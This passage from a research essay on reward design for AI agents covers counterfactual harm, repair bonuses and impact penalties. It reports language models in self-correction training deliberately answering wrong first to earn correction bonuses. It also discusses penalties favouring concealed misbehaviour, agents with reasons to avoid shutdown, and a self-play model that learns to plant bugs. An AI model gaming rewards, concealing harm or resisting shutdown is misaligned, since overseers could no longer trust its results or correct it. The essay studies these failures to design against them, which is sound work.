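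- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the second robot did not spill anything. If we hold that fixed, the floor would have stayed clean had the first robot idled, so the first robot is penalized.

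Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out effects that occur through the other robot's response, much as a path-specific objective does. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to leave out gives the modeller too much freedom. *Counterfactual harm* replies that people ask different questions about harm. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, has harmed Bob directly even though Bob is better off overall.

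The accounts differ more sharply over failures to prevent harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice could give Bob a golf club but keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve would not have dared if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default level of well-being must be higher than Bob's after the robbery. But by the same standard Alice harmed him too, because a club would have protected him. Richens and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since Alice only failed to help. Under their own definition, her default is to keep the clubs, so she does no harm.

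The sliding cup is a similar case, but for the office robot, the verdict they reject is the useful one. If the default is idling, the robot does no harm by letting the cup fall, so it is charged nothing and earns 4 by wiping up the spill. If failing to prevent a spill counts as causing it, a charge above 5 makes the robot steady the cup.

But charging the robot for every such failure would go too far. The robot could also have prevented a visitor's spill by blocking the doorway, so it would be charged for letting people in with coffee. In another case from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier,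 even though he could not have saved him.

A designer can get a narrower result by giving the robot duties, like those of the shop clerk. Its default would be to steady any cup within reach but not to stop people at the door. This works for cups, but the designer has to think of each duty in advance, and the robot is not penalized for failing to prevent a harm that no listed duty covers.

The choice of definition can also change the size of a harm. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent, instead of 0 and 10 percent. For Treatment 1, they count patients who die but would have survived with Treatment 2, which is 80 percent of the 20 percent who die. For Treatment 2, they count everyone the treatment kills, including those who would have died of the disease. Their default is being cured.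 They point out that if the default were no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that if a doctor ignores a guideline to give Treatment 1, the default should be Treatment 1. By that standard, withholding treatment harms 30 percent of patients.

### Measuring the harm before the repair

The designer can accidentally restore the original exploit under either definition by judging the shift as a whole. A robot that spills coffee and cleans it up leaves the floor as clean as if it had idled. If only the final state matters, the robot has harmed nobody, so it incurs no penalty and keeps its reward of 3. If each dirty step counts as a harm of 2, the robot is penalized 2 and still gains 1.

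Richens and colleagues describe a similar problem in which Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, but Alice still harmed him. The designer should therefore charge the robot for a spill when it happens and keep the charge after the robot cleans up.

### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the result of an action that an agent did not take. In an office, we may be able to infer from camera footage that the floor would have stayed clean otherwise. In medicine, a trial shows how many patients survive each treatment, but not which of the survivors would have died under the other treatment.

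*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) limits harm instead of charging for it. The systems it studies give an expert a short list of possible answers, from which the expert must choose. The list can improve average accuracy, but it causes harm when the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. The designer sets a maximum average rate of harm, and the method finds settings that stay below it.

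They can estimate this rate from answers that experts gave without the system, so nobody has to risk harm by deploying it first. This requires assuming that shortening a list never makes an expert miss a right answer that is still on it. No experiment can confirm this assumption for individual decisions. Experiments can test a weaker assumption about averages, but it yields only upper and lower limits on the harm. Data from two studies with human participants showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

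*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) draws a similar distinction, for people deciding whether to use an AI system, between mistakes the system causes and those the person would have made anyway.

In the more recent *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply a charge to decisions made in sequence. The charge is proportional to the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action. In their example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but an average harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second point reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

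The harm rate depends on the correlation between people's outcomes under the two treatments, which cannot be determined from any data. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment, and the new treatment is better by 1 on average. By Li and colleagues' formula, 24 percent of people do worse with the new treatment if the correlation is 0, but only about 1 percent do if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. A designer who sets a charge from such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

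In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a different problem when there are more than two options. They constructed an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth of patients die, and five sixths still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half are cured with side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
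| Weak antibiotics | One sixth are cured without side effects, and five sixths develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics |

In an example from Sawant and Stensrud, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped more people than it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always produce a consistent ranking. But the three options can rank in any order, depending on how the doctor values each outcome.

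The circle arises because the default changes with each comparison and because a small loss counts as much as a large one. A designer who always compares the robot's action with the same default, and weighs harm by its size, gives each action a single score. Ranking actions by these scores cannot produce a circle, so this objection is weak against a fixed charge.

### How large the charge must be

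People can often see a harm without being able to trace it to its source. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company running the service sees the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it.

Let p be the probability that someone correctly traces a spill to the robot. The expected charge is then p × h, and the robot has no reason to make spills if

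h > (b − c − f) / p,

where b is the bonus and c and f are the efforts of spilling and cleaning. With a bonus of 5 and a total effort of 2, the charge must be above 3 divided by p. To make the robot go round a cup in its way, it must be above 5 divided by p.

| Share of the robot's spills that people trace to it | Charge that deters deliberate spills | Charge that makes it go round a cup |
|---|---|---|
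| 100% | above 3 | above 5 |
| 50% | above 6 | above 10 |
| 20% | above 15 | above 25 |
| 5% | above 60 | above 100 |

The designer also has to know p. If the designer thinks people trace 20 percent of spills but they trace only 10 percent, a charge of 20 averages 2 per spill, and the agent still earns 1 from each cycle.

Large, rare charges are also hard to learn from. If people trace one spill in five to the robot, it has about a one in three chance of making five spills without being charged for any. By then it would have gained 15 in reward, and training would have reinforced the habit.

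Better tracing of harm would reduce the charge needed. Researchers have begun to build tools for this, including *AUDITA* (2026), which comes with a benchmark for tracing harmful outcomes to particular AI agents.

### The cost of wrongful blame

A large charge makes mistakes expensive for a robot that has done nothing wrong. Let w be the share of visitors' spills for which people blame the robot if it cleans them up. Cleaning then earns

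4 − w × h

on average. With a charge of 15, this is negative if w is above 4/15, or about 27 percent, and the robot stops cleaning. With a charge of 25, the limit is 16 percent, and with a charge of 60 it is below 7 percent.

This calculation assumes that nobody blames the robot for spills it leaves alone. If people would blame it just as often whether or not it cleans, cleaning does not add to its losses and it keeps cleaning. But people who see the robot mopping up a spill may assume it caused the spill. The same suspicion can make the robot leave its own spills on the floor. With a charge of 15, it leaves them if cleaning up would raise its chance of being charged by more than 27 percentage points.

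A charge that deters deliberate spills without discouraging repair has to lie between 3/p and 4/w. Such a charge exists whenever w is less than four thirds of p. This holds even for a method that is no better than guessing, which blames the robot equally often for its own spills and other people's. If the robot must also go round cups, w has to be less than four fifths of p.

Reducing the bonus widens the range. If the bonus is 3 and one spill in five is traced, a charge just above 5 is enough to deter deliberate spills. The robot gains 2 by cleaning a visitor's spill, so it keeps cleaning them as long as people wrongly blame it for less than almost 40 percent of the spills it cleans.

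### Harms with many causes

Suppose the robot brings full cups of coffee to visitors, who sometimes spill them. If the designer charges only the person holding the cup, the robot can earn more bonuses by handing out more coffee. If the designer charges everyone whose actions were necessary for the spill, the person who made the coffee is charged too. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language models work together, describes research showing that an agent's effect on the outcome often spreads through other agents' responses.

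One answer is that the charges do not have to add up to the harm. The robot has no reason to hand out coffee for the sake of the bonuses if its expected charge exceeds its gain, however much blame the visitor deserves. But charging every contributor in full discourages useful work that carries a small risk.

The designer can divide the charge instead. Some methods in the survey use the Shapley value, an agent's contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined in. If two robots spill coffee on the same spot at the same moment, each is charged half. The designer then has to double the charge to deter either of them.

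### Too much caution

An agent that avoids harm above all else can miss large benefits. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5). Surgery brings a full cure (utility 1) but carries a small risk of death. If the patient's present condition is the default, medication does no harm, so an agent that only minimizes expected harm will refuse surgery however small the risk.

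Weighing harm against benefit avoids this extreme. If surgery kills 1 percent of patients and medication is the default, an agent using Richens and colleagues' formula still chooses surgery unless λ is above 98. Their investment example shows that harm aversion can also lead to less caution than ordinary risk aversion. An assistant manages $80 that Alice has invested in shares, and it can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. A risk-averse assistant never makes this trade. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market losses like losses it caused. A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment. It makes the safe trade if λ is above about 12 and otherwise multiplies her stake by 20.

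A charge designed for poor tracing is also too harsh where tracing is good. Suppose a delivery earns the office robot 5 and has a 50 percent chance of causing a spill, which the robot would clean up at once. The expected harm to the office, at 2 per dirty step, is only 1. If the charge is 15 and a camera catches every spill, an accident leaves the robot 15 − 4 = 11 worse off, counting the 4 it gains from cleaning up. That averages 5.5 per delivery, more than the 5 it earns, so the robot refuses the delivery. In a corridor where people trace one spill in five, the same charge averages 3 per spill, so an accident leaves the robot 1 better off.

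The designer could set a different charge for each place. Alternatively, the designer could charge the robot for the harm it expected to cause, so that it would not be charged for pure bad luck. This would require knowing the robot's beliefs, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests can be inferred approximately from data.

### Harm that nobody traces

The robot is charged only for harm that someone traces to it, so it can reduce its charges by causing less harm or by being harder to trace. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that penalties for detected misbehaviour can favour concealed misbehaviour and that larger fines can strengthen this effect, while withdrawing the reward or paying for honest reports need not favour concealment. Raising the charge is therefore a poor substitute for better tracing.

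### The office robot with a charge

The table shows how much the robot gains by making the first choice in each row instead of the second. All three columns include the bonus of 5. In the last two columns, the robot has a duty to steady cups, so letting one fall counts as causing a spill. In the last column, people trace one spill in five, and cleaning does not affect whether they trace it.

| First choice, compared with second | Charge of 6, idling as default | Charge of 6, duty to steady cups | Charge of 15, one spill in five traced |
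|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a visitor's spill, or leave it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean up its own accident, or leave it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spill and clean once, or idle | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Let the sliding cup fall and clean up, or steady it | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Knock over a cup in its way and clean up, or go round it | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The charge meets all four requirements if tracing is reliable and the robot has a duty to steady cups. Unlike the penalty for dirty floors, it gives the robot no reason to block visitors who might spill their coffee. Without the duty, it fails the fourth requirement as badly as the plain bonus did. Poor tracing makes the charge less effective at meeting the third and fourth requirements, and wrongful blame could keep it from meeting the first two.

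Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the bonus. Without a bonus, the designer would not need a charge to stop the robot from causing spills, but would need another way to get it to clean.

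## Is a separate payment for repair needed? Evidence from language models that correct themselves

A penalty for dirty floors was enough to make the office robot clean them. If rewarding good results always works, a repair bonus is a needless risk. Research on self-correction in language models directly tests whether it does. A model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. A wrong first answer corresponds to the spill, and a right second answer to the clean floor. The developer can reward only right answers, or add a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

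### Models that stopped revising

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that was bad at checking its own work. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, it got 52.6 percent right at the first attempt. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a new version. Accuracy fell to 41.4 percent, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6 percent of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent.

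Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer improved both answers but not the gain from the first to the second, because the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, the model gets the same reward whether it improves a poor first answer or gives its best answer at once and repeats it. Only the first strategy helps with new problems that the model initially gets wrong. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections did little better, with second answers scoring at most 1.8 points higher than first answers.

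The incentive was already right, since a model rewarded for its second answer gets more reward by correcting a mistake. But a model that rarely tries a different answer will rarely receive the reward that would teach it to revise. The robot that wandered about before finding the mop had the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and applies a strong KL penalty to the first, a training cost that grows as the model's first answers drift from those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

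α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The model gains α for a correction, loses α for spoiling a right answer, and gets no bonus if nothing changes.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
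| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |

Even without the bonus, the model improved by 2.6 points between answers, so rewarding results taught it some revision once the first stage had trained it to try new answers. The bonus raised final accuracy by another 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. This is modest evidence that the bonus helps, but it doesn't show that the bonus is necessary.

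### When a wrong first answer pays

In the second stage, the total reward for both answers is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). A model that is right both times gets 2, and a model that is wrong and then right gets 1 + α. If training credits the first answer with this whole sum, the model gets more reward by making an error and correcting it whenever α is above 1. This is the office robot's condition, b > c + f, where the bonus b is α, the reward c lost by getting the first answer wrong is 1, and f is 0 because correcting the answer takes nothing off the reward.

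Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, as did Abbasloo and Cheng when they reimplemented SCoRe in 2026. With that value, a model earns 11 by answering wrongly and then correcting itself, but only 2 by answering correctly both times. Even a model that usually fails to correct its deliberate mistakes can gain from making them. If it corrects them with probability q, it earns 11q on average, which is more than 2 when q is above about 18 percent.

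SCoRe's first answers on MATH nevertheless improved, because Kumar and colleagues credited each answer only with its own reward. The first answer received none of the later bonus, so a wrong one received no reward. MONA blocks multi-step exploits in a similar way.

Suppose that training instead credits the first answer with the second answer's reward at a discount γ. Erring first is then worth γ(1 + α), and being right both times is worth 1 + γ, so erring pays if

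γα > 1.

With α = 10, any γ above 0.1 gives the model a reason to err on purpose. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1. There γα is only 0.8, too low to give the model that reason, and the model went back to repeating its first answer.

Crediting the answers separately also changes what the bonus does. By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so the model can influence only the term (1 + α)r₂, not −αr₁. By this derivation, the bonus in SCoRe gives the same training signal, on average, as a reward of 11 instead of 1 for every right second answer, including those that repeat a right first answer. A comparison with a plain reward of 11 would test this, but Kumar and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

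A developer who wants to credit the first answer with all later rewards can add a reward of αr₁ for that answer. This cancels the −αr₁ in the bonus, as in potential-based shaping, and the total reward becomes r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

| First answer, second answer | Bonus on the second answer only | Extra payment for the first answer too |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 11 |
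| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The table uses α = 10, but with the extra reward, being right both times earns 1 more than being wrong first for any α.

### Models that learned to err

At least three research groups have seen models make their first answers worse so they could then correct them. Abbasloo and Cheng mention this without giving figures. The other two groups' experiments are more informative because they also varied the rewards.

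In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a corrected answer received a higher reward than an answer that was right from the start, first-answer accuracy collapsed. They concluded that the model was intentionally giving wrong answers to get the higher reward for correcting them. When they instead gave the higher reward to answers that were right from the start, the model hardly improved between its first and second answers.

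The evidence is a pair of accuracy curves, which alone can't show why the model erred. But accuracy collapsed when the order of rewards favored errors and not when the order was reversed, so deliberate error is a good explanation.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters to write short programs. They credited the whole exchange with

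(r₂ − r₁) + w·r₁,

where w is the weight given to the first answer. With w = 0, only the change between answers counts, and training often raised the reward by deliberately lowering r₁. With w = 1, only the second answer counts, and the model did not learn to revise. With w = 2, training became unstable. Cho and colleagues settled on 0.5. On a set of programming problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters then got 45.0 percent right at first and 54.2 percent after revising.

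At w = 0.5, a model still earns 1 by being wrong and then right and only 0.5 by being right both times, yet its first answers did not collapse. The likely reason is that it was poor at corrections. If it corrects its mistakes with probability q, erring first earns q on average, while being right both times earns w. Erring therefore pays only if

q > w.

The trained model got 55 percent of the problems wrong at first and then corrected its answers to 11 percent of all the problems, so q was about 0.2. That is above 0 and below 0.5, which fits the results at both weights. The calculation is approximate, because Cho and colleagues rewarded the share of tests a program passed, and a planted mistake may be easier to correct than a genuine one. But it suggests that a reward that is safe for a weak model may become unsafe as the model gets better at repair.

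### Adjusting the payments to each question

Wang and colleagues' own method, AdaPO, varies the rewards according to how often the model gets each question wrong. It samples several first answers and calculates P, the share that are wrong. Corrections earn a larger reward than answers that were right from the start if P is above a threshold, and a smaller one if P is below it. This is meant to teach the model to correct itself on questions it finds hard and to keep its right answers on questions it has mastered.

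In their worked example, the threshold is 0.6 and P is 0.5. The last column applies the same formula to a harder question.

| First answer, second answer | Half of first answers wrong | 80% of first answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, right | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Right, wrong | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, wrong | −1.25 | −1.4 |

On the harder question, a model still earns more reward by getting the first answer wrong and correcting it than by being right both times. Erring on purpose also raises P, which could keep a question in the range where corrections earn the most. AdaPO counters this with a KL penalty on the first answer. The penalty grows with the difference between the two rewards. When being right both times earns more, AdaPO applies the penalty to the second answer instead, to discourage the model from simply repeating its first.

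Averaged over eight benchmarks, the results are as follows.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| SCoRe, as reimplemented by Wang and colleagues | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| AdaPO with fixed payments for the final answer only | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| AdaPO without the adjustable KL penalty | 56.2% | 58.6% |
| AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% |

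The fixed rewards were the same for any right final answer, regardless of the first answer. With them, the model's final answers scored 1.3 points lower than its first answers. This supports Kumar and colleagues' finding, in a different kind of model, that rewarding the final result may fail to teach revision. Without the adjustable KL penalty, accuracy was lower but first answers did not collapse, so the adaptive rewards seem to account for most of the benefit.

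### Attempts to repeat SCoRe

Other researchers have had mixed results with SCoRe. In Wang and colleagues' version, first answers were worse than the untrained model's on seven of the eight benchmarks, and on one, accuracy fell from 54.3 to 39.4 percent. Deliberate errors could explain such a drop, but so could a training method poorly suited to image questions.

Abbasloo and Cheng found instead that average first-answer accuracy rose after SCoRe training, from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Gemma's accuracy was still about 4 points lower than with the other training methods and varied much more from run to run. Their description doesn't make clear whether the first answer received credit for the later bonus. If it did, the models' first answers became more accurate on average despite a strong incentive to get them wrong.

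Cho and colleagues could not get SCoRe's first stage to work on their small Qwen model. The KL penalty on the first answer grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero. They suspected that the model's second answer was usually a near copy of its first, so keeping the first answer fixed also kept the second fixed. Of the model's wrong second answers, 93 percent were almost identical to the first answer, compared with 32 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. After they fine-tuned the small model to give second answers that differed from its first, training no longer collapsed. A KL penalty can therefore protect first answers only in a model that already revises to some extent.

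### Removing the gain from a mistake

A developer can also design training so that it doesn't credit the mistake. In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) collect a model's wrong answers to maths problems and later show them to the model again. The model writes an analysis of what went wrong and then a new solution. If the new solution is right, training credits only the analysis, so the old wrong answer gets no credit for making the correction possible.

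Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 64.8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.6 to 77.8 percent for one with 7 billion. When training credited the new solution as well as the analysis, accuracy was 1.4 and 1.7 points lower, respectively. The experiments show that crediting only the analysis helps learning, but they did not test for deliberate errors, so they do not show that it prevents the exploit. There is reason to expect that it would, because training never reinforces the wrong answer.

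Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, discourage mistakes while still rewarding repair. Their method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer reached by sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. A separate, smaller model checks for flaws. They suggest that a right answer that depends on a lot of self-correction can count as flawed. If the detector treats it that way, correcting a mistake earns more than leaving it but less than not making it.

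Because training compares each attempt with the average for the same question, the effect of the middle payment changes over time. Training reinforces a flawed success while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because the average is below 0, and discourages it once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers and the average rises above 0. In the experiments, models relied on self-correction early on and later moved towards solutions that were right throughout. The evidence for this shift is that responses became shorter, which is an indirect measure.

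To encourage careful reasoning, Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was sure of and skip the others, which left gaps in its reasoning.

Abbasloo and Cheng reward a model for correcting a flawed first answer. They acknowledge that this could encourage it to give wrong first answers in order to correct them, so they checked whether training made first answers worse. The model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the answer reached in that argument is right, and then answers again. It earns 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a right judgment. The reward for the final answer doubles if both earlier answers were wrong, because the model must then work out a right answer instead of choosing one it already has. A model that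 errs and recovers can therefore earn at most 2.4 (2 + 0.4), the same as a model that is right throughout (1 + 1 + 0.4).

In that one case, a tie gives the model no positive reason to be right at first, but a wrong first answer is risky because the model may fail to correct it. The method also deducts 0.5 when the model abandons a right answer and another 0.5 when it refuses a valid correction. After training, first-answer accuracy was 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and 36.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B, both higher than for the untrained models.

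### Learning to revise without a bonus

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, trained models to correct themselves without a separate reward for repair. Their models write a solution, check it, and try again if the check finds an error. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of a wrong solution followed by a check and a correct solution, without training them to imitate the wrong solution. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 1 for each correct check.

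On 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose by 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.6 points for the 70B version. These gains include both better first solutions and better revision.

If the developer adds them up, even these rewards favor a model that first gets the solution wrong and then corrects it. A wrong solution, a right check, a right solution and another right check earn 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while a right solution and a right check earn 2. The developer can prevent this by crediting each solution and each check only with its own reward during training.

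Zhao and colleagues' results, like SCoRe's without the bonus, suggest that a repair bonus addresses a learning problem more than an incentive problem. A model rewarded for results already has a reason to revise, but it may not try revising often enough to discover that revising works. Examples of corrections can get it started, as can a first training stage that keeps its first answers from changing. A developer who can use either has little need for the bonus. The bonus is more attractive when a model has no good examples to learn from and is too weak for the first stage, but Cho and colleagues' results show that the developer must then set the rewards carefully.

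### Repeated rounds of training

Some people have conjectured that deliberate mistakes could arise even if each round of training rewards only the latest answer. Suppose a company trains a model on conversations that an earlier version wrote, keeps the best responses, and repeats the process. A tendency to make small mistakes and eagerly correct them might lower scores slightly in the first round. But it would also put more mistakes into the conversations used in the next round, where the same tendency would raise scores if the judge rated corrections highly enough. This resembles selecting clumsy robots by their total bonuses.

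One weakness of the conjecture is that a careful model would also correct the mistakes it found in those conversations, and would earn as much for doing so. So the tendency to plant mistakes grows only if it comes with a stronger tendency to correct them. Developers could test this by tracking the rate of errors in first answers from round to round.

### Paying one role to plant bugs

Some training creates problems on purpose. Recorded bugs are too scarce to train a repair model on, so in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a single model play two roles. The generator edits a copy of a correct program so that it fails at least one test, and the fixer tries to repair it. The fixer earns 1 if the repaired program passes every test. The generator earns 1 if the fixer's success rate is neither too high nor too low, and loses reward if the bug is invalid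 or if the fixer always or never succeeds.

This arrangement explicitly rewards causing damage, but the damage stays in copies that nobody uses. The fixer can't create extra work for itself, because it only repairs the program it is given. An office robot could practise the same way on simulated spills.

The method has a different flaw because its tests check whether a program is broken but not whether the bug is realistic. The generator increasingly produced bugs that were hard to fix but unlike real ones, and the fixer's success on bugs introduced by people rose at first and then declined. Choi and colleagues then rewarded the generator for bugs that resembled a set of 900 reference examples, and mixed those examples into the fixer's training. With these changes, the average repair rate was 7.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play.

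Because both roles share the same weights, the finished model has practised planting bugs as well as fixing them. A company that deploys it as a repair tool would want to check that it never plants bugs in real code, especially if the model gets an extra reward for each repair.

### From wrong answers to harm

A wrong answer to a maths problem in training hurts nobody. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn the exploit through training when doing so increases reward, but not that it would injure someone to collect a bonus. Developers usually train their models to avoid harming people, which might discourage the exploit. But the condition b > c + f has no term for the victim's loss, so the incentive is no weaker when the harm is serious.

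The exploit was also unusually easy to carry out. The model always got a second attempt and could always replace a wrong answer, and every correction was identified using an answer key. In an office or a hospital, someone else might repair the harm before the agent does, or nobody might be able to repair it. The agent's gain from causing harm would then be smaller and less certain.

But most of the models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion parameters, and newer models should be better at repair. The condition q > w implies that the better a model is at repair, the more reward it gains from planting mistakes. Planted harm would also be harder to notice outside training. Wang and colleagues could see the collapse because they had an answer key and could measure first answers separately. A company that rewards an agent for each bug it fixes may see only that the number of repairs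 is going up.

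## Should an agent be credited for undoing its own damage?

If the designer gives the office robot no reward for cleaning up its own spills, the robot has no incentive to spill on purpose or to wipe up after an accident. Giving it the plain bonus for those repairs restores both incentives.

In research on side effects, offsetting means that an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues treated it as a fault because, under the inaction baseline, their agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, letting it break. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (2020) later argued that agents often should offset. The stepwise inaction baseline, which researchers preferred at the time, never gives agents an incentive to do so.

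### An open door and a red light

Krakovna's argument rests on two cases. In one, an agent opens the front door to leave for the shop. The door then stays open if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it.

Inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, don't solve this. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version of the case from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, in which wind through an open door will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the whole penalty as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the broken vase. Closing the door then saves the vase but doesn't cancel the penalty.

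In the other case, an agent drives along a straight road and earns a reward when it arrives. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at the same speed unless the agent intervenes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision and the agent incurs the penalty. By the time the car reaches the light, running the light has become the default.

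Suppose the pedestrian's death carries a penalty of 10 and nothing else counts. The table shows the total penalty for the trip.

| At the red light | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Stepwise baseline, all changes | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gains nothing by stopping, and it loses another 10 if the measure counts every change from the default. Under the inaction baseline, the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent avoids the penalty by stopping. For the same reason, it has an incentive to close the door.

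A designer could also keep the stepwise baseline and refund the 10 when the agent stops. The signed credits behind a difference reward work this way. But the designer would then have to judge that the pedestrian's survival is a gain, and impact penalties are meant to work without such judgments. In the discussion of the post, Adam Shimi asked whether the baseline should carry a value, since it is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a disaster. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes only what happens by default. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each new environment.

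### Keeping the agent from undoing its task

Krakovna's answer to the vase problem is that offsetting is bad when it undoes something the task was meant to achieve. The agent takes the vase off the belt to save it, so putting it back would undo what the task achieved. Closing the door would not, because the agent opens it only to get to the shop, and letting strangers in is no part of the task.

No baseline in use can make this distinction, so Krakovna relies on a task reward for every state in which the vase is intact. If this reward is 1 per step and the penalty for differing from the baseline is smaller, an agent that lets the vase break loses more in reward than it avoids in penalties.

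If the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so putting it back in danger counts as a change. The method assumes that task rewards are rare and that none are given for progress. It also needs a rollout at each restart to penalize the agent for later damage from something like a door it left open.

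Restarting the baseline would help the office robot. With the ordinary inaction baseline, a penalty large enough to stop the robot from making spills also penalized it for keeping the floor clean after a visitor's spill. Suppose the penalty is 4 per step and the baseline restarts as soon as the robot earns a bonus. The robot then earns 5 − 1 = 4 for cleaning a visitor's spill, and the clean floor becomes the new baseline. If it makes a spill and cleans it up, its total reward is −1 − 4 + 4 = −1.

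Lindner and colleagues object to relying on the task reward for three reasons.

- A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore harmful side effects of the finished task.
- Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and that researchers need a new baseline. The lack of a finished state matters least for repair, which ends when the thing is mended. The incentive to avoid shutdown is more serious. Replacing rewards for clean steps with penalties for dirty ones can instead give the robot a reason to end its shift early.

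### Dynamic inconsistency

In the same discussion, Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise baseline makes an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices.

Suppose a robot is penalized for changing how quickly it could press a red button, measured as 0.9ⁿ if it needs n steps. Walking to its goal takes the robot from seven steps away from the button to three, for a total penalty of about 0.25. If it first locks itself out of pressing the button for the next seven steps, n rises from 7 to 8, for a penalty of about 0.05. The walk then adds no penalty, because the lock would delay the robot just as long if it stood still. Locking itself out of a button it wasn't going to press therefore reduces the robot's total penalty by about 0.20.

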